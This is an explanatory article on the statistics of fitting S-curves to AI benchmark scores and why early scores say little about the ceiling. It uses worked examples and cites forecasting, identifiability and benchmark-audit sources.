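# Fitting S-curves to AI capability scores before the midpoint

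## What does an S-curve fitted to a capability score try to predict?

Researchers measure an AI model's capability by counting how many tasks it solves from a fixed collection, called a benchmark. To predict future scores, a forecaster can plot the scores of successive models by release date, fit a curve to the points and extend it. A rising straight line or exponential eventually passes 100 percent, which no such score can do, so forecasters often choose an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. The practice is older than AI. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) lists the spread of technologies, the course of epidemics and the growth of populations among the things people have modelled with sigmoids.

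### Forty tasks and three scores

Suppose a cybersecurity test has 40 tasks. One model solves 5 percent of them. A model released six months later solves 10 percent, and another, six months after that, solves 19 percent (averaged over repeated runs). A forecaster wants to know when some model will reach 80 percent.

Each of these scores is a pass rate, the percentage of a test's tasks that a model solves. The scores here are invented, but the test resembles a real one. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 "capture the flag" challenges from professional-level hacking competitions, in which the player exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden string. A model gets 1 for a task if it finds the string and 0 if it does not. The eight models tested solved between two and seven tasks, or 5 to 17.5 percent. The fastest human teams had needed 2 minutes for the easiest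 challenge and almost 25 hours for the hardest. Without hints, no model solved a challenge that had taken those teams longer than 11 minutes.

Forecasters of dangerous capabilities usually fit the curve to the frontier series, the best score that any model has reached up to each date. OpenAI's o1-preview came out after Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet but solved only 10 percent of Cybench, compared with 17.5 percent for the older model, so it adds no point to the series. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, apply the same rule, dropping any model that an earlier one outscored. They do this because the best model at a given time determines what people can automate and is the most likely source of new risks. The resulting series is short, since few models set a record.

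### Who wants the date

The 80 percent in the example is a threshold, and the crossing date is when the fitted curve reaches it. The curve doesn't determine the threshold, so someone has to decide what score would make a model dangerous, or at least worth preparing for. Sometimes forecasters choose a threshold for convenience. Pimpale and colleagues projected dates for 90 percent on Cybench and on a software engineering test, and called that figure an arbitrary marker of strong performance.

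Developers have a more pressing reason to pick a threshold, because some safeguards have to be ready before the model is. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has written a template for a developer's safety policy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Under the template, a model enters the cyber risk tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing it. Before releasing the model, the company must have identity checks on users of the advanced hacking functions, and monitoring for misuse. There are similar tiers for help with biological and chemical weapons and for models that can carry out AI research on their own. For biology, the template uses test scores directly, so a model that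 performs about as well on the proxy benchmarks as certain named models counts as having reached the tier. If a company learns that a model has crossed a threshold only by testing the finished model, it is too late to meet the requirement to have security in place before development.

Regulators also want the date. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has yet reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions and uncertainties. The EU's AI Office receives all of this unredacted. A fitted S-curve is an obvious way to produce such an estimate,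 though the Code does not prescribe a method.

### The curve and its three parameters

The commonest S-curve is the logistic curve:

f(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here t is the date and f(t) is the score on that date. L is the ceiling, the score at which the curve flattens, and doubling it doubles the curve's height at every date. The growth rate k sets how abrupt the rise is, and doubling it makes the same rise take half as long. The midpoint t0 is a date, and changing it shifts the curve left or right without changing its shape.

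Long before the midpoint the curve is almost a plain exponential, with a score that doubles every ln 2 / k units of time. What bends it is easier to see in the differential equation from which Sandberg and colleagues start:

f′(t) = k · f(t) · (1 − f(t)/L)

The slope is proportional to f × (L − f), the current score times the room left below the ceiling. Growth is therefore slow near the bottom, where f is small, and near the top, where L − f is small. The two factors always add up to L, and a product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the curve is steepest at f = L/2. The curve reaches this score at the midpoint, t = t0, where the formula gives L / (1 + 1). People also call the midpoint the inflection point because growth is fastest there, with a slope of kL/4.

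The logistic curve is symmetric, so it is steepest at exactly half its ceiling. The Gompertz curve, another popular S-curve, is steepest at about 37 percent of its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues see no general reason why a real process should follow the symmetric version.

In the example, the forecaster sets the ceiling at 100 percent and calculates the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks for each model. The ratios are 5/95, 10/90 and 19/81, each 2.11 times the one before. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, this ratio grows by a constant factor over equal periods, so one such curve runs exactly through all three scores, though real scores would scatter around it. Its growth rate is ln 2.11 divided by six months, or about 0.125 per month. The ratio reaches 1, meaning half the tasks are solved, about 11.6 months after the third model. The score is then rising by about 3 points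 a month, compared with just under 2 at the third model. The ratio reaches 4, or 80 percent solved, about 11 months later, so the forecaster's answer is 23 months after the third model.

### What comes off the fit

A fit of this kind yields a ceiling, a midpoint date and a crossing date, and they are easy to run together. The ceiling is a prediction about a level: how high scores on this test will ever go. The midpoint date is when the scores should be climbing fastest. The crossing date depends on the threshold T as well as on all three parameters of the curve:

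crossing date = t0 + (1/k) · ln(T / (L − T))

If the threshold is half the ceiling, the logarithm is zero and the crossing date is the midpoint. As the threshold approaches the ceiling, the crossing date moves later without limit, and a threshold at or above the ceiling has no crossing date. In the example, lowering the ceiling from 100 to 90 percent with the same growth rate and midpoint delays the 80 percent date by five and a half months. With a ceiling of 80 percent, the curve never reaches the threshold. Predicting even just the crossing date therefore requires an assumption about the ceiling.

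In a fixed-ceiling fit, the forecaster sets the curve's ceiling, L, in advance, usually at 100 percent, and estimates only the growth rate and the midpoint. In a free-ceiling fit, the forecaster estimates all three from the scores. Pimpale and colleagues use fixed ceilings, set at a full score for every test except RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which 1 is the expert baseline and models can score higher. For RE-Bench, they set the ceiling at 1.67, an estimate of the best achievable result.

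For the three invented scores, fixing the ceiling at 100 percent and estimating it from the data give the same curve, because the only logistic curve through those exact numbers levels off at 100 percent. Small changes in the scores could move the estimated ceiling a lot, since scores from before the midpoint carry very little information about it. A fixed ceiling is an assumption, so the fitted curve gives no evidence for it. An estimated ceiling looks like a finding, and readers who see an estimate of 60 percent may be tempted to conclude that AI will stall there.

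### Running out of tasks

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a pass rate has to flatten as the test runs out of unsolved tasks, even if the models keep improving. Once a model solves 38 of 40 tasks, its successors can solve at most two more, however good they are. Something similar happens at the bottom of the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score zero.

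They make the relation between score and ability explicit. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the benchmark, α a number that reflects how widely the difficulty of its tasks varies, and σ the logistic function with a ceiling of 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The score has bounds and C has none.

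Suppose capability grows by a constant amount g per month. The score then traces a logistic curve in time, with growth rate k = αg and its midpoint on the date when the models' capability matches the difficulty of the test. Continuing the example at the same steady pace gives these figures:

| Months after the first model | Pass rate | Tasks still unsolved, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 38 |
| 6 | 10% | 36 |
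| 12 | 19% | 32 |
| 18 | 33% | 27 |
| 24 | 51% | 20 |
| 30 | 69% | 12 |
| 36 | 82% | 7 |
| 42 | 91% | 4 |
| 48 | 95% | 2 |

Capability rises by the same amount from each row to the next, but the score rises by 18 points between months 18 and 24 and by fewer than five between months 42 and 48. Anyone watching only the score would think progress was slowing from about month 30, even though the models were still improving at the same rate. If the tasks had been harder, the same models would have reached the midpoint later.

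A score with a maximum levels off near that maximum whether ability is speeding up, growing steadily or coming to a halt, so the levelling off is not evidence that AI progress is slowing. This argument doesn't require ability to grow steadily, which nothing guarantees, or to be captured by a single number. Ho and colleagues concede that no single number really captures what a model can do, and they chose one for simplicity.

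This has since happened on Cybench, where scores went flat while hacking ability improved unusually fast. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber results that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, reports that four Claude models, the last of them Mythos Preview, scored 89, 96, 100 and 100 percent on 35 of the 40 tasks. Mythos Preview therefore showed no improvement on those tasks over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic (2026) reported a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many other benchmarks, and an outside analysis, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), points to a jump in hacking ability too. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into a single index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months.

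*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has observed. It found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. Tests can saturate quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index: "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." A plateau far below the maximum score, say at 40 percent on a test with sound tasks, may well mean instead that current models have met a real obstacle. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and note that a new kind of model can end it.

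The highest possible score on a test can be below 100 percent. In ExploitGym, models try to turn 898 known software flaws into working attacks, but its designers told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow the required attack. A perfect hacker would score around 65 percent, and a curve that flattened there would reflect the share of flaws that allow the attack.

The ceiling of a fitted curve, the highest score a test allows and a limit to what AI can do are three separate quantities, and a single test's pass rates give direct evidence about only the first two. To study whether AI progress has sped up or slowed down, researchers look for measures that no single test caps. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses indices that combine many benchmarks, along with METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model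 completes with a stated probability.

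## Why do scores from before the midpoint say so little about the ceiling?

The scores in the example, 5, 10 and 19 percent, lie exactly on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent. If the third model had solved one fewer task, the same calculation would have given a ceiling of 29 percent, and with one more task, it would have given no ceiling. The lower half of a logistic curve has nearly the same shape whether the ceiling is low or high, so tiny differences between scores determine the fitted ceiling.

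### Nearly an exponential

Long before the midpoint, the term exp(−k(t − t0)) in the denominator of the logistic curve is much larger than 1, so dropping the 1 changes little. That leaves

f(t) ≈ L · exp(k(t − t0)) = [L · exp(−k·t0)] · exp(kt)

This is an ordinary exponential with growth rate k and starting level L·exp(−k·t0). Early scores can determine both numbers, but the starting level depends on both the ceiling and the midpoint, and early scores can't separate the two. Halving the ceiling and moving the midpoint earlier by ln 2 / k, about 5.6 months in the example, leaves the exponential unchanged. With a ceiling of 50 percent and the earlier midpoint, the curve passes through 4.8, 9.1 and 16.0 percent instead of 5, 10 and 19, so the lowest score hardly changes.

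Only the curve's departure from the exponential carries information about the ceiling. Write E(t) for the exponential. The logistic curve is then L·E / (L + E), and it falls short of the exponential by the fraction

(E − f) / E = f / L

At every date, a logistic curve is below the exponential it follows early on by exactly the percentage of the ceiling that the score has reached. When the score is a tenth of the ceiling, the curve is 10 percent below the exponential, and at the midpoint it is 50 percent below.

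In the example, the third score should therefore be 19 percent below the exponential, which passes through 5.3, 11.1 and 23.5 percent. That is a gap of 4.5 points. But the forecaster has only the scores, and a slower exponential that passes through 5.12, 9.87 and 19.03 percent comes within 0.13 points of all three. To tell a ceiling of 100 percent from no ceiling at all, the forecaster would have to detect differences of about an eighth of a point in each of the first two scores and less in the third.

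Adding more scores from the lower half doesn't remove the problem. The table compares a logistic curve that has a ceiling of 100 percent to the exponential 0.51·exp(0.69x), where x is time from the midpoint in units of 1/k.

| x | Logistic curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| −3 | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| −2 | 11.9% | 12.8% |
| −1 | 26.9% | 25.6% |
| 0 (midpoint) | 50.0% | 51.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 101.7% |
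| 2 | 88.1% | 202.7% |

The two curves are never more than 1.8 points apart up to the midpoint, but one unit of time later they are 29 points apart. If the scores stop at a quarter of the ceiling, the match is even closer, with the exponential 0.64·exp(0.85x) staying within 0.4 points of the logistic curve up to that point.

The exponential can imitate the S-curve only because it grows more slowly, at a rate of 0.69 instead of 1. A forecaster who knew the true growth rate from another source could tell the curves apart, but one who has to estimate it from the same scores can always offset a much higher ceiling with a slightly lower rate.

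### Changes that cancel

The same point can be put in terms of sensitivities, meaning how far the predicted score moves when one parameter changes a little. Write s for f/L, the share of the ceiling reached so far. Raising the ceiling by one point raises the score by s points. Delaying the midpoint by one month lowers the score by kL·s(1 − s) points. Dividing the second effect by the first gives

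−kL(1 − s)

Far below the ceiling, 1 − s is close to 1, so the ratio is close to −kL at every date. In the example, 1 − s falls only from 0.95 at the first model to 0.81 at the third. The two sensitivities are therefore nearly proportional, and a later midpoint can offset the effect of a higher ceiling on the early scores. In *Supplementary Algorithms and Figures from Inference-based assessment of parameter identifiability*, Daly, Gavaghan and colleagues (2018) call a parameter unidentifiable when the data cannot constrain it, and show how such compensation between parameters can make a parameter unidentifiable.

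The Fisher information matrix measures how much information a set of observations provides about the parameters. It has a row and a column for each parameter. If the scores have independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, each entry is the product of the sensitivities to two parameters, summed over all dates and divided by the variance of the errors. *Experimental Design for Stochastic Models of Nonlinear Signaling Pathways* sets out the standard result that the inverse of the matrix gives the approximate variances of the estimates when there are plenty of data. If two sensitivities are exactly proportional, the determinant of the matrix is zero and it has no inverse. For early scores on a logistic curve they are almost proportional, so the matrix is nearly singular and its inverse has very large entries.

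Suppose each of the three scores in the example has a standard error of one point. A forecaster who already knew the growth rate and the midpoint could estimate the ceiling with a standard error of 4.5 points. If the midpoint is also unknown, the standard error rises to 85 points, and if the growth rate is unknown as well, it rises to about 480. The last two figures shouldn't be taken literally, because the calculation assumes small errors, but they mean that the scores are compatible with ceilings from not far above the latest score to infinity. Numerical analysts call such an estimate ill-conditioned, meaning that a slight change in the data changes it greatly.

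The ceiling is still knowable in principle. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022) distinguish structural identifiability, which means that unlimited noise-free data would determine the parameters, from practical identifiability, which depends on the data available. A logistic curve is structurally identifiable, and three noise-free scores are enough to determine it. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* derives a similar result for a more flexible logistic model, in which a noise-free record of new cases determines the final size of an epidemic. The ceiling is hard to estimate in practice because of where on the curve the observations lie.

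Sharp and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated data based on the regrowth of a coral reef. Each fit used 30 observations, split equally between two or three dates. When they estimated the growth rate and the ceiling from an early and a middle date, the region of plausible values was finite but extremely wide, even though they treated the starting level as known. Early data are more useful for estimating the parameters that govern early growth. When the unknowns were the growth rate and the starting level, the same two dates gave better estimates than observations spread over early, middle and late dates.

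More precise early measurements are a poor substitute for later ones. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* fits a logistic model to simulated measurements of a lab-grown tumour's radius. Measurements over 21 days, with noise of 20 micrometres, gave both a lower and an upper limit for the final size. Using 22 measurements from the first five days, with noise of only 2 micrometres, gave a good estimate of the growth rate but only a lower limit for the final size, which must exceed the largest radius so far.

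Biologists can sometimes change the ceiling during an experiment and watch the response. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) finds that doing this early helps less than doing it later, because the ceiling has little influence on early growth. Forecasters of AI scores can't run this experiment, so they have to wait for better models.

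### Working out a ceiling from three scores

For three scores at equal intervals, a short formula gives the ceiling exactly. It starts from the reciprocal of the logistic curve:

1/f(t) = 1/L + (a constant) · exp(−kt)

After subtracting 1/L from the reciprocal of each score, what remains shrinks by the same factor over each interval. For scores y0, y1 and y2, this means

(1/y1 − 1/L)² = (1/y0 − 1/L) · (1/y2 − 1/L)

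Solving for L gives

L = [y1²(y0 + y2) − 2·y0·y1·y2] / (y1² − y0·y2)

The denominator is zero for pure exponential growth, in which each score is the same multiple of the one before. Early scores on an S-curve grow almost exponentially, so their denominator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. In the example, the denominator is 100 − 95 = 5 and the numerator is 500, so the ceiling is 500 / 5 = 100 percent.

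If the first two scores stay at 5 and 10, the formula simplifies to L = 100 / (20 − y2). The ceiling then depends only on how far the third score falls below 20, the score pure doubling would give. The table shows the effect of small changes in the third score, with intervals of six months as before.

| Third score | Ceiling | Midpoint, in intervals after the first score | Growth factor per interval | Months from third model to 80% |
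|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 50% | 2.7 | 2.25 | never |
| 19% | 100% | 3.9 | 2.11 | 23 |
| 19.5% | 200% | 5.1 | 2.05 | 15 |
| 20% | none | none | 2.00 | 12 |

Raising the third score by two points can change the forecast from no model ever reaching 80 percent to one reaching it within a year. On a 40-task test, two points is less than a single task. A higher third score also raises the fitted ceiling, which delays the midpoint but brings the 80 percent date closer. A forecaster who reports only the later midpoint might give the impression that danger has receded.

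A pass rate can't reach 200 percent, but the formula doesn't include that limit. A forecaster can rule out the last two rows of the table by setting the ceiling in advance, which means assuming its value.

Errors in the earlier scores change the fitted ceiling more. If the second score is 11 percent instead of 10, with the others at 5 and 19, the fitted ceiling drops from 100 to 31 percent. If the second score is 9 percent, the fitted curve has no ceiling.

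The estimated ceiling is much less sensitive to small score changes when the scores fall on both sides of the midpoint. For scores of 20, 50 and 80 percent, the denominator is 2,500 − 1,600 = 900, and the ceiling is again 100 percent. Lowering the third score by one point, to 79, lowers the ceiling only to 97 percent, whereas the same change halved it in the early series.

### How exact is a pass rate?

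A point is a small error for a pass rate. If a test's tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar tasks, the standard error of a pass rate p on n tasks is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At a pass rate of 19 percent, the standard error is about 6 points on a 40-task test and about 1.8 points on a 500-task test. Even on the larger test, lowering the third score by one standard error gives a ceiling of 36 percent, and raising it by one standard error gives no ceiling. Even if the first two scores were exactly right, reducing the standard error of the ceiling to 20 points would require a standard error of 0.2 points on the third score, which would take about 38,000 tasks.

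The formula is somewhat pessimistic for two reasons. First, it includes the luck of which tasks ended up in the test. A forecaster who cares only about these 40 tasks can ignore that part of the error and reduce the rest by running each model many times. Second, all the models face the same tasks, so their scores share some of the error. If an easy selection of tasks raised every score by a tenth, the fitted ceiling would rise by a tenth and the midpoint would not move. Error that affects one model and not the next does ruin the fit. A single score can easily be a point or two too low if the evaluators gave that model poor tools or prompts, and running more tasks doesn't correct this.

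### Simulated fits

Researchers can check how close a fit comes to the true ceiling by using simulated scores, for which the ceiling is known. Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis ran some 35,000 such fits for *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), varying the size of the errors and the part of the curve that the data covered. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the estimated ceiling will be within 20 percent of the truth, with 90 percent confidence. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis gives the confidence as 95 percent for the same conditions, but the original abstract and a later paper by both researchers give 90 percent.

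These conditions are hard for AI tests to meet. If accuracy to within 10 percent means a standard error of 10 percent of the score, a test needs about 100 tasks at a pass rate of 50 percent, about 430 at 19 percent and 1,900 at 5 percent. A 40-task test is too small at all three rates. The rule also presumably depends on a longer series of scores than AI forecasters have. With five scores from the example's curve, each with a 10 percent error and the last just past the midpoint, the Fisher calculation gives a standard error of about 50 points for the ceiling.

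*Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19* (Debecker and Modis, 2020) reproduces the 1994 results for data that cover only the first 20 percent of the curve. In those fits, a growth rate 10 percent lower could go with a ceiling up to twice as high. The three invented scores show the same pattern, since raising the third score from 18 to 19.5 lowers the fitted growth rate by 11 percent and quadruples the ceiling. Debecker and Modis interpret the correlation in their fits as a real trade-off, in which things that grow more slowly end up larger. For fits to simulated data with added noise, the simpler explanation is that a higher ceiling compensates for a lower growth rate.

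Sandberg and colleagues ran a smaller simulation with a true ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and a midpoint at time 0. They took five scores, at times −5 to −1, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is larger than any of the first three scores. They then estimated the parameters by Bayesian updating, with a uniform prior from 0 to 2 for the ceiling. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the true rate.

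These averages overstate how much the data reveal about the ceiling, because the starting range is centred on the true value. A forecaster who learned nothing from the data would also have answered 1 every time. Sandberg and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger than the averages suggest, and a forecaster of AI scores gets only one trial. Their conclusion that outside knowledge of the growth rate helps is still sound, and it agrees with the Fisher calculation, in which knowing the rate cut the standard error of the ceiling from 480 points to 85.

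In *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (December 2025), Cook fitted the same curve to sets of 16 scores, with the same noise and no starting assumptions about the ceiling. Cook placed the scores at random times between −5 and a cut-off, and planned to fit a thousand sets for each cut-off.

| Last possible score at time | True curve has reached | Fitted ceilings (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% of ceiling | fitting failed |
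| 0 | 50% of ceiling | fitting failed |
| 2 | 88% of ceiling | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| 3 | 95% of ceiling | 0.90 to 1.18 |

In the first two rows, the software failed to find a best-fitting curve. That would be expected if many combinations of ceiling and midpoint fit the scores about equally well, but it is weaker evidence than a wide range of estimates would be, since another program might have returned an answer. In the third row, even with scores reaching up to 88 percent of the ceiling, the worst fit overestimated the ceiling by 70 percent.

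Adding more scores from the same stretch of the curve didn't fix the fits that failed, but it did narrow the range of estimates when the fit worked. One of Cook's readers tried 10,000 scores from the left tail with a Bayesian method that always returns an answer. The growth rate had a 90 percent probability of being between 0.91 and 1.01, but the ceiling and the midpoint remained poorly determined.

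### The midpoint is only a rule of thumb

In the Fisher calculation, the uncertainty in the ceiling shrinks gradually as each new model adds a score to the example's series, with no sudden change at the midpoint. The calculation assumes that every score has a standard error of one point and that the true ceiling is 100 percent.

| Latest score | Scores in the series | Standard error of the ceiling, in points |
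|---|---|---|
| 19% | 3 | 480 |
| 33% | 4 | 88 |
| 51% | 5 | 23 |
| 69% | 6 | 8 |
| 82% | 7 | 3.5 |
| 91% | 8 | 1.9 |

Every new score cuts the uncertainty in the estimated ceiling by roughly half or more. Just past the midpoint, the uncertainty is still 23 points, too much to tell whether scores will level off at 80 percent or reach 100. These uncertainties would be several times larger on a 40-task test, where the standard error of a score runs from about 3 points near the bottom to 8 in the middle. The estimate becomes useful somewhere between the midpoint and the top, and sooner if the scores are more precise.

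Daly and colleagues found a similar shift in a logistic model that ran from time 0 to time 30. Measurements up to time 10 were sensitive to the growth rate and largely insensitive to the ceiling, while measurements from time 20 onwards were sensitive to the ceiling and largely insensitive to the growth rate. Sandberg and colleagues plotted how well different combinations of ceiling and midpoint fitted a noisy curve as more data arrived. At first, a very wide range of combinations fitted about equally well. The range later shrank to a long, narrow band in which a higher ceiling went with a later midpoint. It shrank towards a single point only after still more data arrived.

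Sandberg and colleagues mention a proposal that forecasts become reliable earlier, once the curve has passed a third of its ceiling, but they point out that the study behind it greatly underestimated the ceilings it tried to predict. In the table, the standard error at a third of the ceiling is 88 points.

Any rule of this sort also requires a forecaster to know the ceiling, to tell whether the scores have passed half of it, or a third. A free-ceiling fit can't establish this. With scores of 5, 10 and 18 percent, it would place the midpoint about four months after the third model, but if the third score were 19.5 percent, the estimate would be about nineteen months. Fits to noisy early data also tend to underestimate the ceiling, which makes the midpoint look closer than it is.

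Forecasters can eventually tell from the scores that the midpoint has passed, because the gains from one model to the next start to shrink. In the example, the gains over six-month intervals are 5, 9, 14, 18, 18, 14 and 8 points. The midpoint falls at about month 24, but the first clear drop, from 18 to 14, appears only at month 36, about a month after the curve has crossed the 80 percent threshold. If each score has a standard error of one point, the difference between two successive gains has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a careful forecaster might also wait for the next drop at month 42, when the best model solves 91 percent of the tasks.

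### When the curve isn't logistic

All these calculations assume that the scores follow a logistic curve exactly, apart from noise. An early fit depends heavily on this assumption. The formula for three scores can estimate the ceiling from the bottom of the curve only because the first slight bend in a logistic curve determines the rest of it.

Sandberg and colleagues replace the logistic curve's gradual slowdown with one that starts only when the score reaches half the ceiling. The resulting curve is still S-shaped, but its lower half is exponential. Curves of this kind with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 coincide exactly until the one with the lowest ceiling departs from the exponential. A forecaster could not tell which curve produced the scores below that point, even with infinitely many error-free scores. Fitting a logistic curve to these scores might still produce a definite ceiling, but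 the number would come from the choice of curve, which Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious certainty".

They also give a more realistic case, a simulated infection that spreads through two groups, one with a tenth of the population and the other with the rest. They ran the simulation twice, with different levels of immunity and different incubation periods. The case counts were indistinguishable for 18 days and then diverged sharply. New technologies can spread in a similar way, since the first buyers may have little in common with later buyers, and early sales can't be used to predict how many later buyers there will be.

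A benchmark can have the same structure. Without hints, the first models tested on Cybench solved only challenges that the fastest human teams had finished within minutes. Early scores on such a test show how quickly models are working through the short tasks. If the long tasks require something different, such as keeping to a plan over many hours, the early scores contain no information about when models will solve them. Even then, adding more short tasks would make the fit more precise, but it would not improve the forecast.

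## Does fixing the ceiling at 100 percent solve the problem?

The ceiling of a pass rate seems to need no estimating, since no model can solve more than all of the tasks. A forecaster who accepts this can fix L at 100 percent, which turns the S-curve into a straight line. The logit of a pass rate p, written as a fraction, is ln(p / (1 − p)), and on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(t − t0)

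Ordinary linear regression finds the slope k, and the line crosses zero at the midpoint. The example's scores of 5, 10 and 19 percent have logits of −2.94, −2.20 and −1.45, which rise by 0.75 every six months.

Fixing the ceiling makes the forecast much steadier. With a free ceiling, raising the third score from 18 to 20 percent changed the 80 percent date from never to 12 months after the third model. With the ceiling fixed, the same change moves the date from 24 months to 21. If each score has a standard error of one point, the date then has a standard error of about three months. This steadiness explains why forecasters such as Pimpale and colleagues fix their ceilings.

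But the three months allow only for errors in the scores. The calculation assumes that the curve is logistic, with a floor of exactly zero and a ceiling of exactly 100 percent.

### Four curves through the same two scores

Statisticians use several two-parameter S-curves that run from 0 to 100 percent. Each takes a linear function of time, u = a + bt, and converts u into a pass rate with its own formula. The probit curve's formula is Φ(u), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u.

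| Curve | Pass rate p | u at 5% | u at 10% | u at 80% | Intervals from 5% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 1 − exp(−exp(u)) | −2.970 | −2.250 | 0.476 | 4.8 |
| Logistic | 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) | −2.944 | −2.197 | 1.386 | 5.8 |
| Probit | Φ(u) | −1.645 | −1.282 | 0.842 | 6.8 |
| Gompertz | exp(−exp(−u)) | −1.097 | −0.834 | 1.500 | 9.9 |

Suppose the forecaster has only two scores, 5 percent and then 10 percent one interval later. Because u rises by the same amount in every interval, the number of intervals from 5 to 80 percent is the total rise in u divided by its rise in the first interval. For the logistic curve, this is (1.386 + 2.944) / (−2.197 + 2.944) = 4.330 / 0.747, or 5.8 intervals. All four curves pass exactly through both scores and have a ceiling of 100 percent, but with six-month intervals, they reach 80 percent at times ranging from 29 to 59 months after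 the first model.

A third score hardly helps to tell the curves apart. One interval after the 10 percent score, they predict 19.5, 19.0, 17.9 and 17.0 percent, in the order of the table. That 2.5-point range is well within the error of a score on a 40-task test. Two intervals later, the predictions are 60, 51, 42 and 35 percent. A forecaster could then distinguish the highest curve from the lowest, but by that time the best model would be solving about half the tasks.

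Fitting all four curves to scores of 5, 10 and 19 percent gives the same result. The scores come from a logistic curve, but a least-squares line in each curve's own u passes within half a percentage point of all three. The curves reach 50 percent between 10 and 18 months after the third model, and 80 percent after 17, 23, 27 and 41 months. A standard error of three months understates the uncertainty when the 80 percent dates span two years.

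The complementary log-log curve is the Gompertz curve turned upside down. The Gompertz curve is steepest at 37 percent and then approaches the ceiling slowly, while the complementary log-log curve is steepest at 63 percent and then approaches it quickly.

The right shape depends largely on tasks that no model has solved yet. If capability rises steadily and each model solves every task whose difficulty is below its capability, the pass rate over time follows the cumulative distribution of task difficulty. Normally distributed difficulties give a probit curve. A long tail of very hard tasks gives something like a Gompertz curve, and a long tail of very easy ones gives something like a complementary log-log curve. Choosing the logistic curve by default therefore assumes that the difficulty distribution is symmetric. The time people take on each task offers some evidence about that distribution,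 provided that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

### Tasks that no correct answer can pass

ExploitGym and some other tests have a highest possible score below 100 percent. Wrong answer keys, software tests that reject valid solutions and a model's refusal to attempt some tasks can all lower this limit, called the effective ceiling.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model repairs a fault in an open-source program and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned. If no model could pass those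 82 tasks, the effective ceiling would be about 84 percent. In the six months before publication, the record had risen slowly from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, close to that limit.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in many subjects, has similar faults. Scale AI, one of its makers, states on its results page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, that they removed every error contributors had correctly flagged before they settled on the final set in April 2025. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless passed only 668 questions unchanged in *HLE-Verified*. They revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Reviewers also corrected faulty explanations, so the 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If those questions account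 for the whole gain, they make up between a sixth and a third of the test.

To see what a lower ceiling does to a crossing date, take a threshold of 85 percent and fit the logistic curve to the example's three scores again, each time with a different fixed ceiling:

| Fixed ceiling | Months from third model to 85% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 26 |
| 95% | 28 |
| 90% | 33 |
| 86% | 45 |
| 84% | never |

Lowering the ceiling from 100 to 90 percent delays the projected date of reaching 85 percent by about seven months. If a tenth of the tasks are broken, a model must solve 94 percent of the rest to score 85 percent overall. The three scores don't show which ceiling is right, because every curve in the table passes within 0.04 points of all three. The same change in ceiling delays the projected date of reaching 50 percent by less than a month.

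Akhtar and colleagues note that reliable estimates of the effective ceiling are rarely available, so they use the highest score any model has reached instead. That substitute doesn't help a forecaster when the best score so far is 19 percent. Audits also tend to come late. OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified a year and a half after releasing the test, and it chose which tasks to examine from those a strong model kept failing.

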